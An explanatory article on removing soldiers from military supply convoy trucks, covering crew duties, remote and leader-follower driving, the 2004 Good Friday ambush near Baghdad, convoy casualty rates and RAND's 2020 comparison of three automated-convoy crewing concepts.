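# Crewed and Uncrewed Vehicles in Military Supply Convoys: Crews, Remote Operation and Convoy Protection

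## What a supply convoy's crew does, and how trucks can run without one

A military supply convoy is a group of vehicles that travels together under one commander to bring troops ammunition, fuel, food, water and spare parts. Most of the vehicles are heavy trucks with little or no armour, and in US practice a driver and an assistant driver often share each cab. Several armed forces want to remove some or all of these soldiers from the trucks. A land vehicle with nobody aboard is called an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot. A remote operator, the vehicle's own software, or a combination of the two drives it.

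Besides driving, the soldiers in the cab repair the truck, look after its load, watch the roadside and return fire. Whether a convoy can do without them depends on which of these jobs a machine or a remote operator can take over, and on what happens to the rest.

### How a convoy is organised, and why it draws attack

Much of the public detail on US practice is old. ALSSA, which produces manuals for all the US services, published the current guide for convoy commanders in March 2021 and had a new draft ready in November 2025, but the guide's distribution is restricted. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Convoy Operations Handbook* (2001) is public and describes in full how a convoy is organised.

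The cargo trucks form the main body of the column. A lead vehicle drives far enough ahead to spot a roadblock before the rest reach a possible ambush. Engineers travel near the front if the route may have mines or obstacles. Armed escort vehicles, often called gun trucks, defend the column, and the U.S. Marine Corps estimates that each can protect five to ten other vehicles. A trail officer travels at the rear with mechanics, medical staff and a wrecker, a truck with a crane and winch. The wrecker is used for vehicle recovery, which means freeing, towing or retrieving vehicles that are stuck, broken down or damaged. The convoy commander directs the whole convoy and, in combat, decides whether to destroy a truck that nobody can tow.

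Trucks keep 50 to 100 metres apart so that one mine or one burst of fire hits few of them. At 100 metres, a column of twenty trucks is about two kilometres long. The Marine Corps advises against wider gaps because the vehicles could no longer defend one another. This advice assumes that each vehicle has someone aboard who can defend the others.

Enemies attack supply lines partly because so much depends on them and partly because they are easy to find. NATO's convoy doctrine cites wars such as the one in Afghanistan, where there was no front line and attackers used the unsecured ground that convoys had to cross. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Mathews (2022), a US Army major, describes large, slow convoys on established routes in Iraq and Afghanistan, which the enemy tried to stop with roadside bombs. Changing the route or the hour used to give some protection, but Mathews expects it to fail against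 one or two drones loitering over a bridge or crossroads that the trucks eventually have to pass.

Many of these attacks work by making the convoy stop. For this reason, the U.S. Marine Corps treats the roadblock as the most serious threat, and warns that a lone sniper can do little to a moving convoy but may lure it into stopping inside a larger ambush. This is a problem for self-driving trucks, because their software tends to stop them when something goes wrong. *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a Canadian officer's staff college paper, says that a truck that steers by satellite navigation will probably stop and try to find its path again if it loses the signal.

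### The crew's jobs besides driving

Work on the truck starts before departure. At the staging area, where the vehicles line up in their order of march, inspectors look for a spare tyre, a tow chain, a fuel can and a jack, and check that each load is secure. Trucks with serious faults go back to their units. The U.S. Army's *MOS 88M Motor Transport Operator, Skill Levels 1, 2, 3, and 4* (2013), the training manual for its truck drivers, requires even the most junior of them to do maintenance checks, change a tyre, couple a trailer, free their own truck when it is stuck, and walk ahead of another vehicle to guide it.

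If a truck breaks down, its driver pulls off the roadway and waves the others past, and the first tow vehicle to arrive takes it in tow. Under the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Ground Equipment Battle Damage Assessment, Repair, and Recovery* (2025), the crew makes the first assessment of any damage and, if authorised, does simple repairs such as plugging a tyre. The crew may also try to free a stuck vehicle with the equipment it carries. If that fails, they may ask the crew of another vehicle of the same weight class or heavier to pull it out. Specialists with wreckers handle anything harder.

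Wreckers are scarce, so the U.S. Army and Marine Corps want commanders to rely on ordinary crews as far as possible and keep recovery specialists free for serious cases. Without crews, the specialists would presumably have to handle minor mishaps too, because even when another truck is there to tow the stuck one, somebody has to attach the tow bar.

A large share of a driver's training covers cargo. Drivers tie loads down, carry hazardous goods, work vehicle-mounted cranes and refuel other vehicles. Many of them operate the Palletized Load System (PLS), a heavy truck that lifts its own cargo platforms on and off, and which the Army has used in most of its self-driving trials. A soldier runs the lifting controls, and the U.S. Army recommends monthly practice in loading and unloading, in both automatic and manual modes. It recommends practicing convoy driving just as often. At the destination,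 guides lead the trucks to the unloading area, a procedure that relies on a driver who can follow a guide.

Truck crews also keep watch and form part of the convoy's firepower, even when gun trucks accompany them. At halts, soldiers cover the front, flanks and rear of the column, and air sentries watch and listen for aircraft. When an ambush disables a truck, its occupants get out and return fire. The Virginia National Guard's *Motor Transport Operator Ph I & II*, a course for Army drivers, has students react to roadside bombs and engage targets from a moving vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Train as we fight* tells supply units to prepare to guard their truck convoys without tanks or infantry fighting vehicles alongside.

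After an accident, the main body of the convoy drives on while the crew of the next vehicle stops to help. The first officer or sergeant to reach the scene takes charge of emergency aid and traffic until the trail officer or a medical officer arrives.

The commander does most of the radio work, which includes reporting progress, talking to friendly units along the way, calling for artillery or aircraft, and requesting evacuation of the wounded. Many trucks may have no tactical radio. Their crews use horns, lights, flags and arm signals, and the U.S. Marine Corps considers relaying these signals promptly to be one mark of a disciplined column. An uncrewed truck in the middle of the column breaks that relay unless an electronic link replaces it.

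Crews also deal with civilians. At halts they keep local people away from the vehicles, sometimes with an interpreter's help. After a collision, a US Army driver must fill in an identification card and give it to the other people involved. If the truck has hit a parked car and the owner is absent, the driver leaves the card on the car, notifies the local authorities and waits for them. There is no obvious way to perform this small duty from a control station.

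### Ways to drive with nobody in the cab

**Teleoperation** means driving a vehicle remotely using live video. The operator sits at a control station, which may be in another vehicle or far away, and still does all the steering, accelerating and braking, but sees the road only through cameras and can't feel it. Teleoperation depends on the control link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection between operator and vehicle. If an enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer drive the truck.

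In **leader-follower** driving, a person drives the first truck and the trucks behind repeat its path by themselves, tracking it by satellite position or by camera. The driver chooses the route, the speed and when to stop. *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team* (Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler, 2019) describes a US Army version in which one crewed truck leads three to nine uncrewed ones.

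The main attraction of leader-follower is that it needs fewer soldiers. Mathews calculates that a hypothetical convoy of twenty trucks, with two soldiers in each, would need two soldiers instead of forty. The version that Bobzin and colleagues describe allows at most nine followers per leader, so the same convoy would need two lead trucks and four soldiers. Neither number includes the escorts or the recovery team, who may have more to do than before. Perry points out that when an uncrewed follower cannot continue along the leader's path, a driver has to leave an accompanying armoured vehicle, walk to the truck and drive it, possibly under fire.

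Follower trucks may also detect little of what is around them. The US National Research Council's *Force Multiplying Technologies for Logistics Support to Military Operations* (2014) recommended leader-follower partly because it was simple, since each truck only had to track the one in front and could ignore what was beside or behind it. This makes the driving easier to automate, but software of this kind does none of the lookout's work.

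In **waypoint navigation**, a vehicle drives itself along a series of points that someone chose in advance. Most of the human work is picking and entering the route before departure. After that, a person may watch from a control station and take over when the software cannot handle a situation, which again requires a working control link. A follower truck may also steer by a trail of satellite positions, but the driver of its lead truck has just crossed that ground and seen that it was passable, whereas a pre-set route may have last been checked days earlier.

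Forecasts for trucks that navigate themselves have differed widely. In 2014 the National Research Council thought the technology was ready for established routes with few obstacles, and that two to five years of properly funded research could extend it to rough or unpredictable ones. In 2021 Perry considered it highly unlikely that the Canadian Army could put fully autonomous trucks into its convoys within 10 to 15 years.

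In practice, the modes are combined. A truck can follow waypoints until a fallen tree blocks the road, and then a remote driver can take over. A soldier can also stay in the cab as a monitor while the software drives, which is one of three crewing concepts that the research institute RAND has compared.

An **optionally crewed vehicle** keeps its cab and controls and can run with or without a driver. The National Research Council noted that such a truck saves little weight or fuel because it must still carry every component that a human occupant needs. However, a soldier can get in and drive it away when the software cannot continue, whereas recovering a truck without a cab requires a remote control or a tow.

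### Deciding to steer and deciding to shoot

Military writers say a human is *in the loop* when a machine needs that person's decision to act, and *on the loop* when the person watches and can intervene. A teleoperator is in the loop for every turn of the wheel. Someone who monitors a truck on a pre-set route is on the loop, but only while the control link works and the person is paying attention.

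A vehicle can be autonomous for some decisions and not others, so it makes little sense to ask whether the whole vehicle is "autonomous". Bobzin and colleagues adopt a NATO framework that classifies a system by the relationship between human and machine, the type of decision it automates, and how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is. They reject a single scale of autonomy because they think it causes confusion. By their reasoning, a truck could steer itself with a person on the loop, while a gun on its roof fired only with a person in the loop.

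Driving decisions are separate from decisions to fire, but they can also be a matter of life and death. Perry gives the example of an obstacle in the road. Pushing through it may be right in an ambush but could kill someone in civilian traffic. A human driver makes that judgement along with all the others, but software would have to learn to tell the two situations apart.

The cab often also holds a weapon and someone authorized to use it. All three driving modes replace the driver's work, but none of them takes over the armed defense of the truck. Without a crew, the decision to fire may rest with soldiers in the escort vehicles or with a distant person who controls a mounted weapon, or the truck may have no weapon at all. The National Research Council left open whether automated convoys would be easier to destroy or seize.

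The table lists the crew's jobs under each of the three modes, for trucks with nobody aboard. In the leader-follower column, a crewed lead truck, escorts and a recovery team travel with the uncrewed trucks, while in the other two columns nobody does. Adding escorts to a teleoperated convoy would fill many of its gaps, but it would also put soldiers back on the road. The entries are deduced from the definitions and the list of jobs, so trials and wartime use could prove them wrong.

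| Crew job | Teleoperation | Leader-follower | Waypoint navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, speed and braking | Moves to the remote operator | Software does it in the followers; a person still drives the leader | Software does it; a remote operator may take over |
| Choosing the way | Moves to the remote operator | Moves to the lead crew | Moves to whoever sets the route beforehand |
| Checks before departure | Moves to staff at the base | Moves to staff at the base or the remaining crews | Moves to staff at the base |
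| Changing a tyre, small repairs | Nobody does it on the road | Moves to the lead, escort or recovery crews | Nobody does it on the road |
| Freeing or towing a stuck truck | Waits for a recovery team | Moves to the recovery team or a nearby crew | Waits for a recovery team |
| Securing the load | Moves to the loaders; nobody re-ties it on the way | Moves to the loaders, then to nearby crews at halts | Moves to the loaders; nobody re-ties it on the way |
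| Unloading and handing over | Moves to the receiving troops | Moves to the receiving troops or the lead crew | Moves to the receiving troops |
| Watching for threats | Moves to the operator, within the camera's view | Moves to the lead and escort crews, who have more road to watch | Nobody does it unless someone watches the video |
| Shooting back | Nobody does it, unless the truck has a remote weapon | Moves to the lead and escort crews | Nobody does it, unless the truck has a remote weapon |
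| First aid | No crew to treat; nobody helps others at the scene | Fewer people to treat; moves to the remaining crews | No crew to treat; nobody helps others at the scene |
| Radio and signals | Moves to the remote operator | Moves to the lead crew | Moves to the control station |
| Dealing with civilians | Nobody does it at the roadside | Moves to the lead and escort crews | Nobody does it at the roadside |

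## The ambush of 9 April 2004 near Baghdad and how crewed convoys defend themselves

On 9 April 2004, insurgents attacked a US fuel convoy on the western edge of Baghdad, and someone had to do almost every job in that table. By evening, eleven of the 43 people who had set out with the convoy were dead, missing or captive.

Richard Killblane, the historian of the Army's Transportation Corps, wrote two accounts of the ambush. *Convoy Ambush Case Studies* (Killblane, 2006) covers it alongside ambushes from Vietnam and other parts of Iraq. *Good Friday Ambush*, a later chapter in the Army history *Tip of the Spear*, follows the vehicles one by one and draws on sworn statements from the Army's inquiry. The accounts differ on some numbers, and the later one is more reliable.

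### The convoy and its route

The 724th Transportation Company, an Army Reserve unit from Illinois, provided most of the escort. Its soldiers would normally have hauled the fuel, but in Iraq civilian contractors did most of the driving and the Army used its truck soldiers as guards. Twenty employees of the contractor KBR crewed 17 tankers and two bobtails, tractors without trailers that can take over the load of a broken-down truck. Seventeen soldiers rode in seven escort vehicles, and six more sat in tanker cabs as armed passengers, or "shooters". The Army had until then resisted putting shooters in the cabs, fearing this would encourage insurgents to target the civilian drivers.

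Army policy required one armed vehicle for every ten trucks, and this convoy had more than one for every three. But few of its seven armed vehicles had much armour, and each carried a single heavy or light machine gun or a grenade launcher.

The fuel was going to Baghdad's airport because insurgents had blown up bridges on the supply routes from Kuwait. Nobody in the company knew the way, and the guide from another unit only vaguely remembered approaching the north gate once. Shortly before departure, the officer in charge of highway operations learned that heavy fighting had closed the route. He wrote an email to warn the unit responsible for relaying route changes, but sent it to himself by mistake.

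### The attack

At about 12:30 the convoy was on a six-lane freeway outside Abu Ghraib, a suburb where US tanks had been fighting for two days. The airport was less than two kilometres away by the direct turn-off, which ran through the middle of the town. The planned route continued west for eight kilometres, then doubled back for six kilometres on another road.

The convoy had warnings of the ambush. The roadside had emptied of people, and someone had scattered rocks, tyres and blocks of concrete across the lanes. A soldier with three US tanks waved at the trucks to go back. First Lieutenant Matthew Brown, the convoy commander, either misread the wave or decided to continue. Continuing was reasonable by the standards of the time, because earlier ambushes had covered at most a few hundred metres of road and a column of loaded tankers is slow to turn round. Killblane estimates that this ambush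 stretched for six to eight kilometres.

The second tanker began to lose power just as the shooting started. Thomas Hamill, who led the contractors, asked Brown for a gun truck to guard it, then told him to abandon the tanker and collect only the driver. Moments later Brown saw a burning tanker ahead and turned off onto the frontage road beside the freeway. One other escort vehicle and three tankers followed him. The rest drove straight on, splitting the convoy in two.

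Bullets soon punctured every tanker, and the leaking fuel made the road so slippery that trucks slid off it. Three tankers crashed or burned on the freeway and a fourth overturned on the exit ramp. Others reached the overpass or the second road before rockets, gunfire or a collision stopped them. A bullet hit Brown in the head. His driver, Specialist Jeremy Church, kept going with a blown tyre, steering with one hand and firing out of the window with the other. He tore open field dressings with his teeth. Church reached a US cavalry company holding a dairy factory on the second road.

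Near the back of the convoy, Sergeant First Class Robert Groff's Humvee, a light military vehicle, stopped repeatedly for stranded people. Groff's crew of three took in seven others, which put ten men in a vehicle built for five at most. They missed Hamill, who was about ten feet from the door when the Humvee pulled away. Insurgents captured him soon afterwards. The Humvee then broke down under fire about halfway to the dairy. Cavalry soldiers came out with tanks and armed Humvees, formed a box around it and brought the survivors in.

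Fourteen of the 26 vehicles did not complete the journey: eleven tankers, both bobtails and Groff's Humvee. In 2006 Killblane put the loss at around seven tankers, but the trucks described individually in the later account add up to eleven. That account also raises the number of wounded soldiers from eight to twelve. Four contractors were also wounded.

Press reports often give seven dead, the number known that evening. Of the four people missing, Hamill escaped after 27 days and the driver Timothy Bell is still missing. Searchers found the remains of the other two, the driver William Bradley in 2005 and Specialist Keith Maupin, whom insurgents had captured, in 2008. The final toll was therefore three soldiers and six civilians dead, and one civilian missing.

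### What an empty truck would have needed

The nine people who died and the two who were carried off, Bell and Hamill, had all set out in tankers or bobtails, which held 26 people in total. None of the 17 soldiers in the escort vehicles died, though many were wounded. *Good Friday Ambush* lists people's positions and fates separately. Taken together, they are about as strong evidence for removing crews from cargo trucks as a single day can provide.

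Uncrewed tankers would also have spared the escorts their most dangerous work. Sergeant Donald Grage's gun truck slowly pushed the failing second tanker along the freeway, and both took heavy fire. Groff's Humvee stopped because people were lying in the road. If nobody had been in the cabs, the escorts could have left every disabled truck where it stood. Insurgents would also have had fewer people to capture, and at least one local cleric, Sheikh Hadithi, aimed to take American prisoners.

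Without drivers in the tankers, the convoy would have needed less first aid, but still some. Church was treating his own commander, who was in an escort vehicle and would have been there either way. At the dairy, medics twice resuscitated Brown.

An uncrewed truck would still have to drive through an ambush to deliver its fuel. The drivers on 9 April steered around wrecks in thick smoke, on flat tyres and over spilled fuel. As Hamill's tanker began to slide on the exit ramp, he told his driver to keep close to the guardrail so that the trucks behind could get past. Specialist Michael Bachman, driving a gun truck, drove straight over a pile of guardrails blocking the road because going around it might have taken him to a hidden bomb. Perry doubted that software could make this kind of judgement about obstacles.

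One episode that day closely resembled leader-follower driving. Bachman missed the exit in the smoke, and the tanker behind him followed on flat tyres. The two vehicles escaped the ambush by accident and found a military police unit. Following him could have done harm if he had driven into a dead end. When Brown turned off the freeway, some drivers followed him and others did not, and it is hard to say which choice was better.

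Returning fire protected both people and trucks. Specialist Craig McDermott, a gunner near the front, began the day with a thousand rounds and had fewer than a hundred left at the dairy. Shooters in the cabs fired as well. One of them, Private First Class Jarob Walsh, aimed at a man on the ground who was raising what Walsh took for a detonator. He held fire, and the man turned out to be an American holding up an identity card. An uncrewed truck has no shooter to protect it, but nobody aboard has to decide in a second or two whether to kill someone.

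People in the convoy also tried to pass on what they knew, but had little success. Only three escort vehicles had military tactical radios. The others relied on handheld sets, citizens' band radios and satellite text devices, which could not communicate with one another. Hamill was typing a warning to other convoys when a bullet went through his arm. Someone wrongly announced that the lieutenant's truck had blown up. Groff called for help on every radio he had before a soldier at the dairy answered on a contractor's handheld. The cavalry battalion commander first noticed the attack when he saw black smoke on the horizon.

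A truck that automatically sent its position and video might have done better than this, if its link held. But the convoy carried a jammer to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, and it could also interfere with the convoy's own tactical radios. Such a jammer could also disrupt the link to a remote driver, even without any enemy jamming.

### From fighting beside the truck to driving through

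Drivers have not always tried to race out of an ambush. In Vietnam's Central Highlands in September 1967, North Vietnamese troops attacked a convoy of 90 trucks protected by two jeeps. One battalion's written drill told drivers to stop in the middle of the road, take cover and shoot back, although most had never learned it. Disabled trucks blocked the road in any case. Within ten minutes the attackers had destroyed or damaged 30 vehicles, killed seven soldiers and wounded 17. An armed aircraft arrived about an hour and a half after the first shots, after the attackers had left.

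The Army responded by building gun trucks. According to HistoryNet, soldiers usually started with a five-ton cargo truck and built a compartment on its bed with double plank walls filled with sandbags. They put two machine guns inside and bolted quarter-inch steel onto the cab. Killblane writes that no convoy with gun trucks in Vietnam ever had a driver captured, a record that ended in Iraq.

Knowledge of how to defend convoys faded between the wars. In *Closing the Convoy Security Gap*, Reves, a Marine officer, looked at Korea, French Indochina and Vietnam and found transport units unprepared each time. Reves blames a Cold War habit of treating convoys as an administrative task and wants transport units to be formally responsible for protecting them.

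In Iraq, military police at first escorted each convoy with two Humvees, whatever the convoy's length. After insurgents killed a KBR driver in June 2003, the company's other drivers refused to drive into Iraq without a military escort, and an Army battalion began building 30 gun trucks. Its mechanics welded sheet metal to Humvees and put boxes of plywood and sandbags on larger trucks, then switched to steel because rough roads shook the sandbags apart. Some crews copied photographs of Vietnam gun trucks found online. Not enough factory-made armour arrived until early 2005.

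How many gun trucks a convoy needs depends on the worst attack it may meet, and commanders have usually had to guess. In Korea they settled on one mounted machine gun for every three cargo vehicles. In Vietnam there was one gun truck for every ten, but each carried three or four guns, so the proportion of guns was about the same. In Iraq before 2005, the usual requirement was one gun truck, with a single gun, for every five vehicles. The 724th had a better ratio than that on 9 April but still had too little firepower.

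Contractors who trained convoy crews in Kuwait began by teaching them to dismount and fight. After hearing from drivers, they changed the drill to leaving the kill zone, the stretch of road under enemy fire, and regrouping a few kilometres beyond it. What a driver should do now depends on where the truck is:

- A truck that has passed the kill zone keeps going to a rally point or a base, and at least one gun truck goes with it.
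- A truck inside the kill zone drives out if it can, while gun trucks fire on the attackers.
- A truck that has not yet reached the kill zone may turn back, wait or drive through, whichever the commander judges least dangerous.

All three choices in the last case can go wrong. On the same Good Friday, insurgents guessed where another convoy would regroup and had a mortar ready in a dump truck. Elsewhere near Baghdad, military police stopped a column of tank transporters because of a roadside bomb, as their rules required, but they stopped it right beside the bomb and would not let the trucks pass. The bomb exploded while the drivers were trying to manoeuvre around the police vehicle. A self-driving truck programmed to halt at the first sign of danger would be following much the same rule.

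Convoys have to compromise on the spacing between vehicles. Killblane considers gaps of 100 metres ideal, and the 724th planned to keep them. But its column then stretched over about three kilometres of road, and Brown and Groff, at either end, had trouble reaching each other by radio. At 100 metres, drivers who dismount are also too far apart to help one another. Killblane found no good example of drivers on foot beating off a well-planned ambush, and thinks they should try it only as a last resort.

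If drivers with rifles can seldom win the fight, removing them reduces a convoy's firepower less than one would expect from their number, which weakens one argument for keeping crews in cargo trucks. Their weapons may still discourage an attack. Killblane reports that convoy crews in Iraq believed in a "porcupine effect", in which insurgents who saw a heavily armed column waited for an easier target. This would be very difficult to prove.

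Vehicle-mounted guns can defeat attackers, but they need crews who know how to use them. In March 2005, insurgents attacked another truck convoy in Iraq, and military police and a gun truck drove round to their flank. The Americans killed 27 insurgents and lost nobody. But every heavy machine gun on the escorting gun trucks misfired after seven rounds or fewer because the crews had set them up badly. When the gunners on two military police vehicles were wounded, nobody took their places.

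In 2004, when a truck could not move, a gun truck normally guarded it while a bobtail came to tow it. Under heavy fire, crews rescued the people and left the vehicle. Killblane advises stranded drivers to stay with their truck until someone picks them up, and tells whoever does so to report it at once. Otherwise, a gun truck may wait under fire for a driver who has already left. On 9 April, Hamill had the only list of the contractors, and after his capture Groff could not say how many were missing.

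If an uncrewed truck were abandoned, there would be no driver to search for, but soldiers would still have to recover or destroy the truck. A cavalry tank crew found Iraqis dancing around Groff's abandoned Humvee and destroyed the vehicle with the tank's main gun. Groff had worried that the insurgents would get its radio. A self-driving truck would carry sensors, software and a radio link that an army would presumably be just as anxious to keep from the enemy. The cavalry also towed one damaged tractor back to the dairy, and soldiers had to attach the cables by hand.

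### Casualties per convoy

The attack on the 724th was exceptionally large, but attacks on convoys were common. *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the Army Environmental Policy Institute, reports how many people were killed or wounded on resupply convoys from 2003 to 2007. In Iraq the number rose from 531 in 2003 to 994 in 2004, then fell every year to 263 in 2007. In Afghanistan it rose from 5 to 75. Resupply accounted for roughly 10 to 12 percent of all Army casualties.

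The yearly figures from Eady and colleagues add up to 3,046. This total may be the origin of a much-repeated estimate, cited by the military news site Task & Purpose, that attacks on fuel and water convoys killed or wounded 3,000 US troops in those five years. But the total includes civilians and covers every kind of supply. If fuel and water made up 70 percent of the loads, as Eady and colleagues assume, those convoys would account for about 2,100 of the casualties.

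Their best-known result is a casualty rate per convoy for the 2007 fiscal year.

| | Iraq, fuel | Iraq, water | Afghanistan, fuel | Afghanistan, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and wounded | 132 | 53 | 38 | 15 |
| Estimated convoys | 5,133 | 3,287 | 897 | 438 |
| Casualties per convoy | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Convoys per casualty | 39 | 62 | 24 | 29 |

Both the casualties and the convoys in these rates are estimates. The Army did not record how many convoys it ran, so Eady and colleagues divided the fuel it bought by the capacity of a standard convoy of 16 supply trucks. For water, they assumed that each soldier drank eight litres a day. For Afghanistan, they used the convoy size from Iraq. They assigned half of all resupply casualties to fuel and a fifth to water because those were the shares of the cargo by volume, so the rates cannot show whether insurgents preferred to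 attack tankers.

They also counted each gallon once, although in their scenario fuel for a brigade in Iraq travelled from Kuwait in four stages, each with its own convoy. The capacity they used, 97,818 gallons, equals the distance-weighted average for the four stages. One "convoy" in the table is therefore closer to a full journey than to a single trip, and the risk per trip was probably lower than the rate.

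An average casualty rate also doesn't show how bad a single day can be. By evening, 23 people from the 724th's convoy were dead or wounded, not counting the missing. At the 2007 rate for Iraq, that many casualties would be expected over about 900 fuel convoys. Besides ambushes, convoys faced improvised bombs. Mathews cites a congressional research study that attributes about 46 percent of US military deaths in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2021 to such bombs, though many of those killed were not on supply convoys.

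Eady and colleagues do not report what share of the casualties were in the supply trucks rather than the escorts, which would be the most useful number for assessing automation. Their standard fuel convoy has 16 supply trucks, each with a driver and a gunman, and four gun trucks with four soldiers each, so two-thirds of the people on the ground ride in the supply trucks. If the danger were equal throughout the column, removing the crews from those trucks would prevent two-thirds of the casualties. On 9 April it would have prevented all the deaths, if insurgents had kept shooting at the uncrewed tankers and not turned their fire on the gun trucks.

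## RAND's comparison of three ways to crew an automated convoy

RAND's 2020 study *Automating Army Convoys* compared three ways of taking soldiers out of supply trucks and recommended the one that removes the fewest. Shawn McKay, a senior engineer, led the study at a RAND centre that the US Army sponsors. He and eight colleagues wanted to know which uses of automated trucks would be workable within one to five years and still reduce casualties. They doubted that trucks with nobody aboard could soon cope with rough ground or an enemy attack.

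For each concept they judged whether the technology was ready, weighed the tactical risks and considered how the soldiers' tasks would change. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) announced the main results, measured as the cut in soldiers at risk against current practice:

- In a **minimally manned convoy**, a crewed truck leads and each automated follower keeps one soldier in the driver's seat, who monitors the system and the road. This puts 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk.
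- In a **partially unmanned convoy**, a crewed truck leads and the followers are empty. The cut is 37 percent.
- In a **fully autonomous convoy**, all the trucks are empty, and people at a control station can drive them remotely if the software fails. The cut is 78 percent.

### Where the percentages come from

RAND's announcement gives the percentages without describing the convoy used to calculate them, but the calculation is easy to do for other convoys. In *Automating Army Convoys*, an article named after the study, Choi quotes McKay as saying that a PLS truck normally carries two soldiers. Minimal manning therefore removes one soldier from each follower truck. A partially unmanned convoy removes both, and a fully autonomous one also removes the soldiers from the lead trucks. The soldiers in gun trucks and command vehicles remain in all three cases.

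The table applies these rules to three convoys, and none of its results are RAND's. The fuel convoy is the standard one from Eady and colleagues, with two of its 16 supply trucks assumed to lead. The heavily guarded convoy comes from NDIA's *What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015), a set of conference slides that includes an Army leader-follower concept. That convoy has nine cargo trucks (three of them leading), six gun trucks and a command vehicle.

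The lightly guarded convoy is hypothetical, with 21 trucks, six of them leading, and a single escort team. Henry (2018), in *Autonomous transportation*, describes an escort team as four vehicles, each with a driver, a commander and a gunner. The convoy's size was chosen to reproduce two of RAND's percentages, so the match is not evidence that RAND used such a convoy.

| | Fuel convoy | Heavily guarded convoy | Lightly guarded convoy |
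|---|---|---|---|
| Lead trucks and followers | 2 and 14 | 3 and 6 | 6 and 15 |
| People in escort and command vehicles | 16 | 21 | 12 |
| People in the convoy, fully crewed | 48 | 39 | 54 |
| Minimally manned | 34 (29% fewer) | 33 (15% fewer) | 39 (28% fewer) |
| Partially unmanned | 20 (58% fewer) | 27 (31% fewer) | 24 (56% fewer) |
| Fully autonomous | 16 (67% fewer) | 21 (46% fewer) | 12 (78% fewer) |

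A fully autonomous convoy still exposes 22 percent of the soldiers, most likely because its escort vehicles have crews. An army gains less from uncrewed trucks when it guards them more heavily, and in the heavily guarded convoy even full automation removes fewer than half of the people. Henry suggests linking uncrewed gun trucks to crewed ones, which would expose fewer soldiers but also leave fewer people in the convoy to decide when to fire.

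In all three columns, the partially unmanned convoy saves exactly twice as many soldiers as the minimally manned one, and the rules give this ratio for a convoy of any size. RAND's figure for the partially unmanned convoy is 37, not the 56 that doubling 28 would give. Either RAND assumed fewer automated trucks in that convoy, or about a third of the soldiers who leave the cabs still travel with it.

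Some of the soldiers in the convoy may be the spare drivers whom Perry, drawing on the RAND study, places in armoured vehicles. In the Army's 2015 concept, the followers' crews move into the gun trucks. Six empty followers would free twelve soldiers, enough to crew four gun trucks. These soldiers would be better protected than in cargo trucks, but the number of people on the road would fall only if they replaced escorts from another unit.

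Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground* cites another RAND finding that minimal manning would make soldiers 38 percent more productive. This is probably the 28 percent cut in soldiers expressed as productivity. If 72 percent of the soldiers move the same cargo, each moves about 1.38 times as much.

These percentages do not forecast casualties, because they treat every seat in the convoy as equally dangerous, and in the ambush of 9 April 2004 some seats were much more dangerous than others. Minimal manning would have changed little that day, because most of the drivers of the 19 tankers and bobtails were already alone. Those trucks held 26 people, so leaving one person in each would have removed seven of the convoy's 43 people, or 16 percent. Six of those seven would have been the armed passengers.

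### Why RAND wanted a soldier in every truck

McKay's main argument concerns obstacles that an automated truck's software cannot handle. When the truck meets one, it stops, and the convoy becomes vulnerable. Developers had mainly tested such software on well-kept roads with standard markings and signs, but a military convoy might have to cross open terrain or drive on bad roads among herds of animals, possibly under attack. A soldier already in the seat can get the truck moving again within seconds, whereas in a partially unmanned convoy somebody has to reach it first.

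The strength of this argument depends on how often the trucks would stop. The Army's 2015 concept called for an average of at least 15,000 miles between failures that shut the system down. Six followers on a 100-mile route cover a total of 600 miles, so a convoy would have one such failure in about 25 trips. But a system that is working properly can still encounter situations it cannot handle. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on drivers of partly automated cars, cite an analysis of one car on public roads that needed its driver every 150 to 250 miles. At that rate, the six trucks would need a person two to four times per trip. The comparison is rough because a follower has a human leader to choose its path but may have a much worse road.

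The 2015 slides also describe how a partially unmanned convoy would respond to a bomb attack. The bomb goes off in front of the first follower in a group of three trucks and damages it. The second follower loses the signal and stops. The lead truck drives out of danger with a gun truck, while everything behind the blast halts and the remaining gun trucks form a defensive perimeter. Once the area is secure, the convoy commander reprograms the undamaged follower to join the next group. Soldiers then get out, attach a tow bar to the damaged truck and hitch it to the last follower.

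A soldier in the second follower could have driven it past the wreck, if the road allowed, without waiting for new instructions. But the truck that the bomb damaged would also have had a soldier in it. In the 2015 scenario nobody needs first aid or rescue, so the escorts can concentrate on defence. If the truck had carried a monitor, they might have had to pull a wounded soldier out of the cab under fire, the kind of stop that delayed Sergeant First Class Groff's crew so long in 2004. A monitor can therefore get a truck moving sooner when the software stops it, but may prolong the halt after a bombing.

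A strong objection to minimal manning is that it keeps a person in every truck a bomb may hit. In the lightly guarded convoy of 21 trucks, every cab would still have someone inside, compared with only the six lead trucks in the partially unmanned version. If a bomb struck one truck at random, the average number of people in its cab would be 2 with full crews, 1.3 with minimal manning and 0.6 with empty followers.

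Whether the monitors are worth the risk depends on the threat. Empty followers look better when roadside bombs are the main danger and a halted convoy can defend itself. But if attackers are waiting for a convoy to stop, a few minutes' delay could lead to more deaths than having monitors aboard. RAND's percentages are not enough to decide the question because they do not include the length of a halt or the chance of an attack during it.

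### The risks of automation and RAND's recommendations

RAND intended minimal manning as a bridge to partially unmanned convoys. The Army would use the automated trucks with soldiers aboard, learn from their experience over a long period and improve the system until the follower trucks could run without them. The study's summary, reproduced in *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, a page from Argentina's army engineering school (Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército), describes the change from two soldiers to one as a major cultural adjustment.

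RAND also urged the Army to write clear, practical technical requirements early in development to reduce risks including cyberattack. An intruder who broke into the trucks' software could presumably halt the convoy without a roadblock. A soldier in the cab could respond, but only if the steering and brakes still worked independently of the compromised software. A fully autonomous convoy has nobody aboard to take over. Perry, again drawing on RAND, notes that such a convoy needs a secure network between the trucks and to the control station, and considers it unsuitable for places where the enemy can attack that network.

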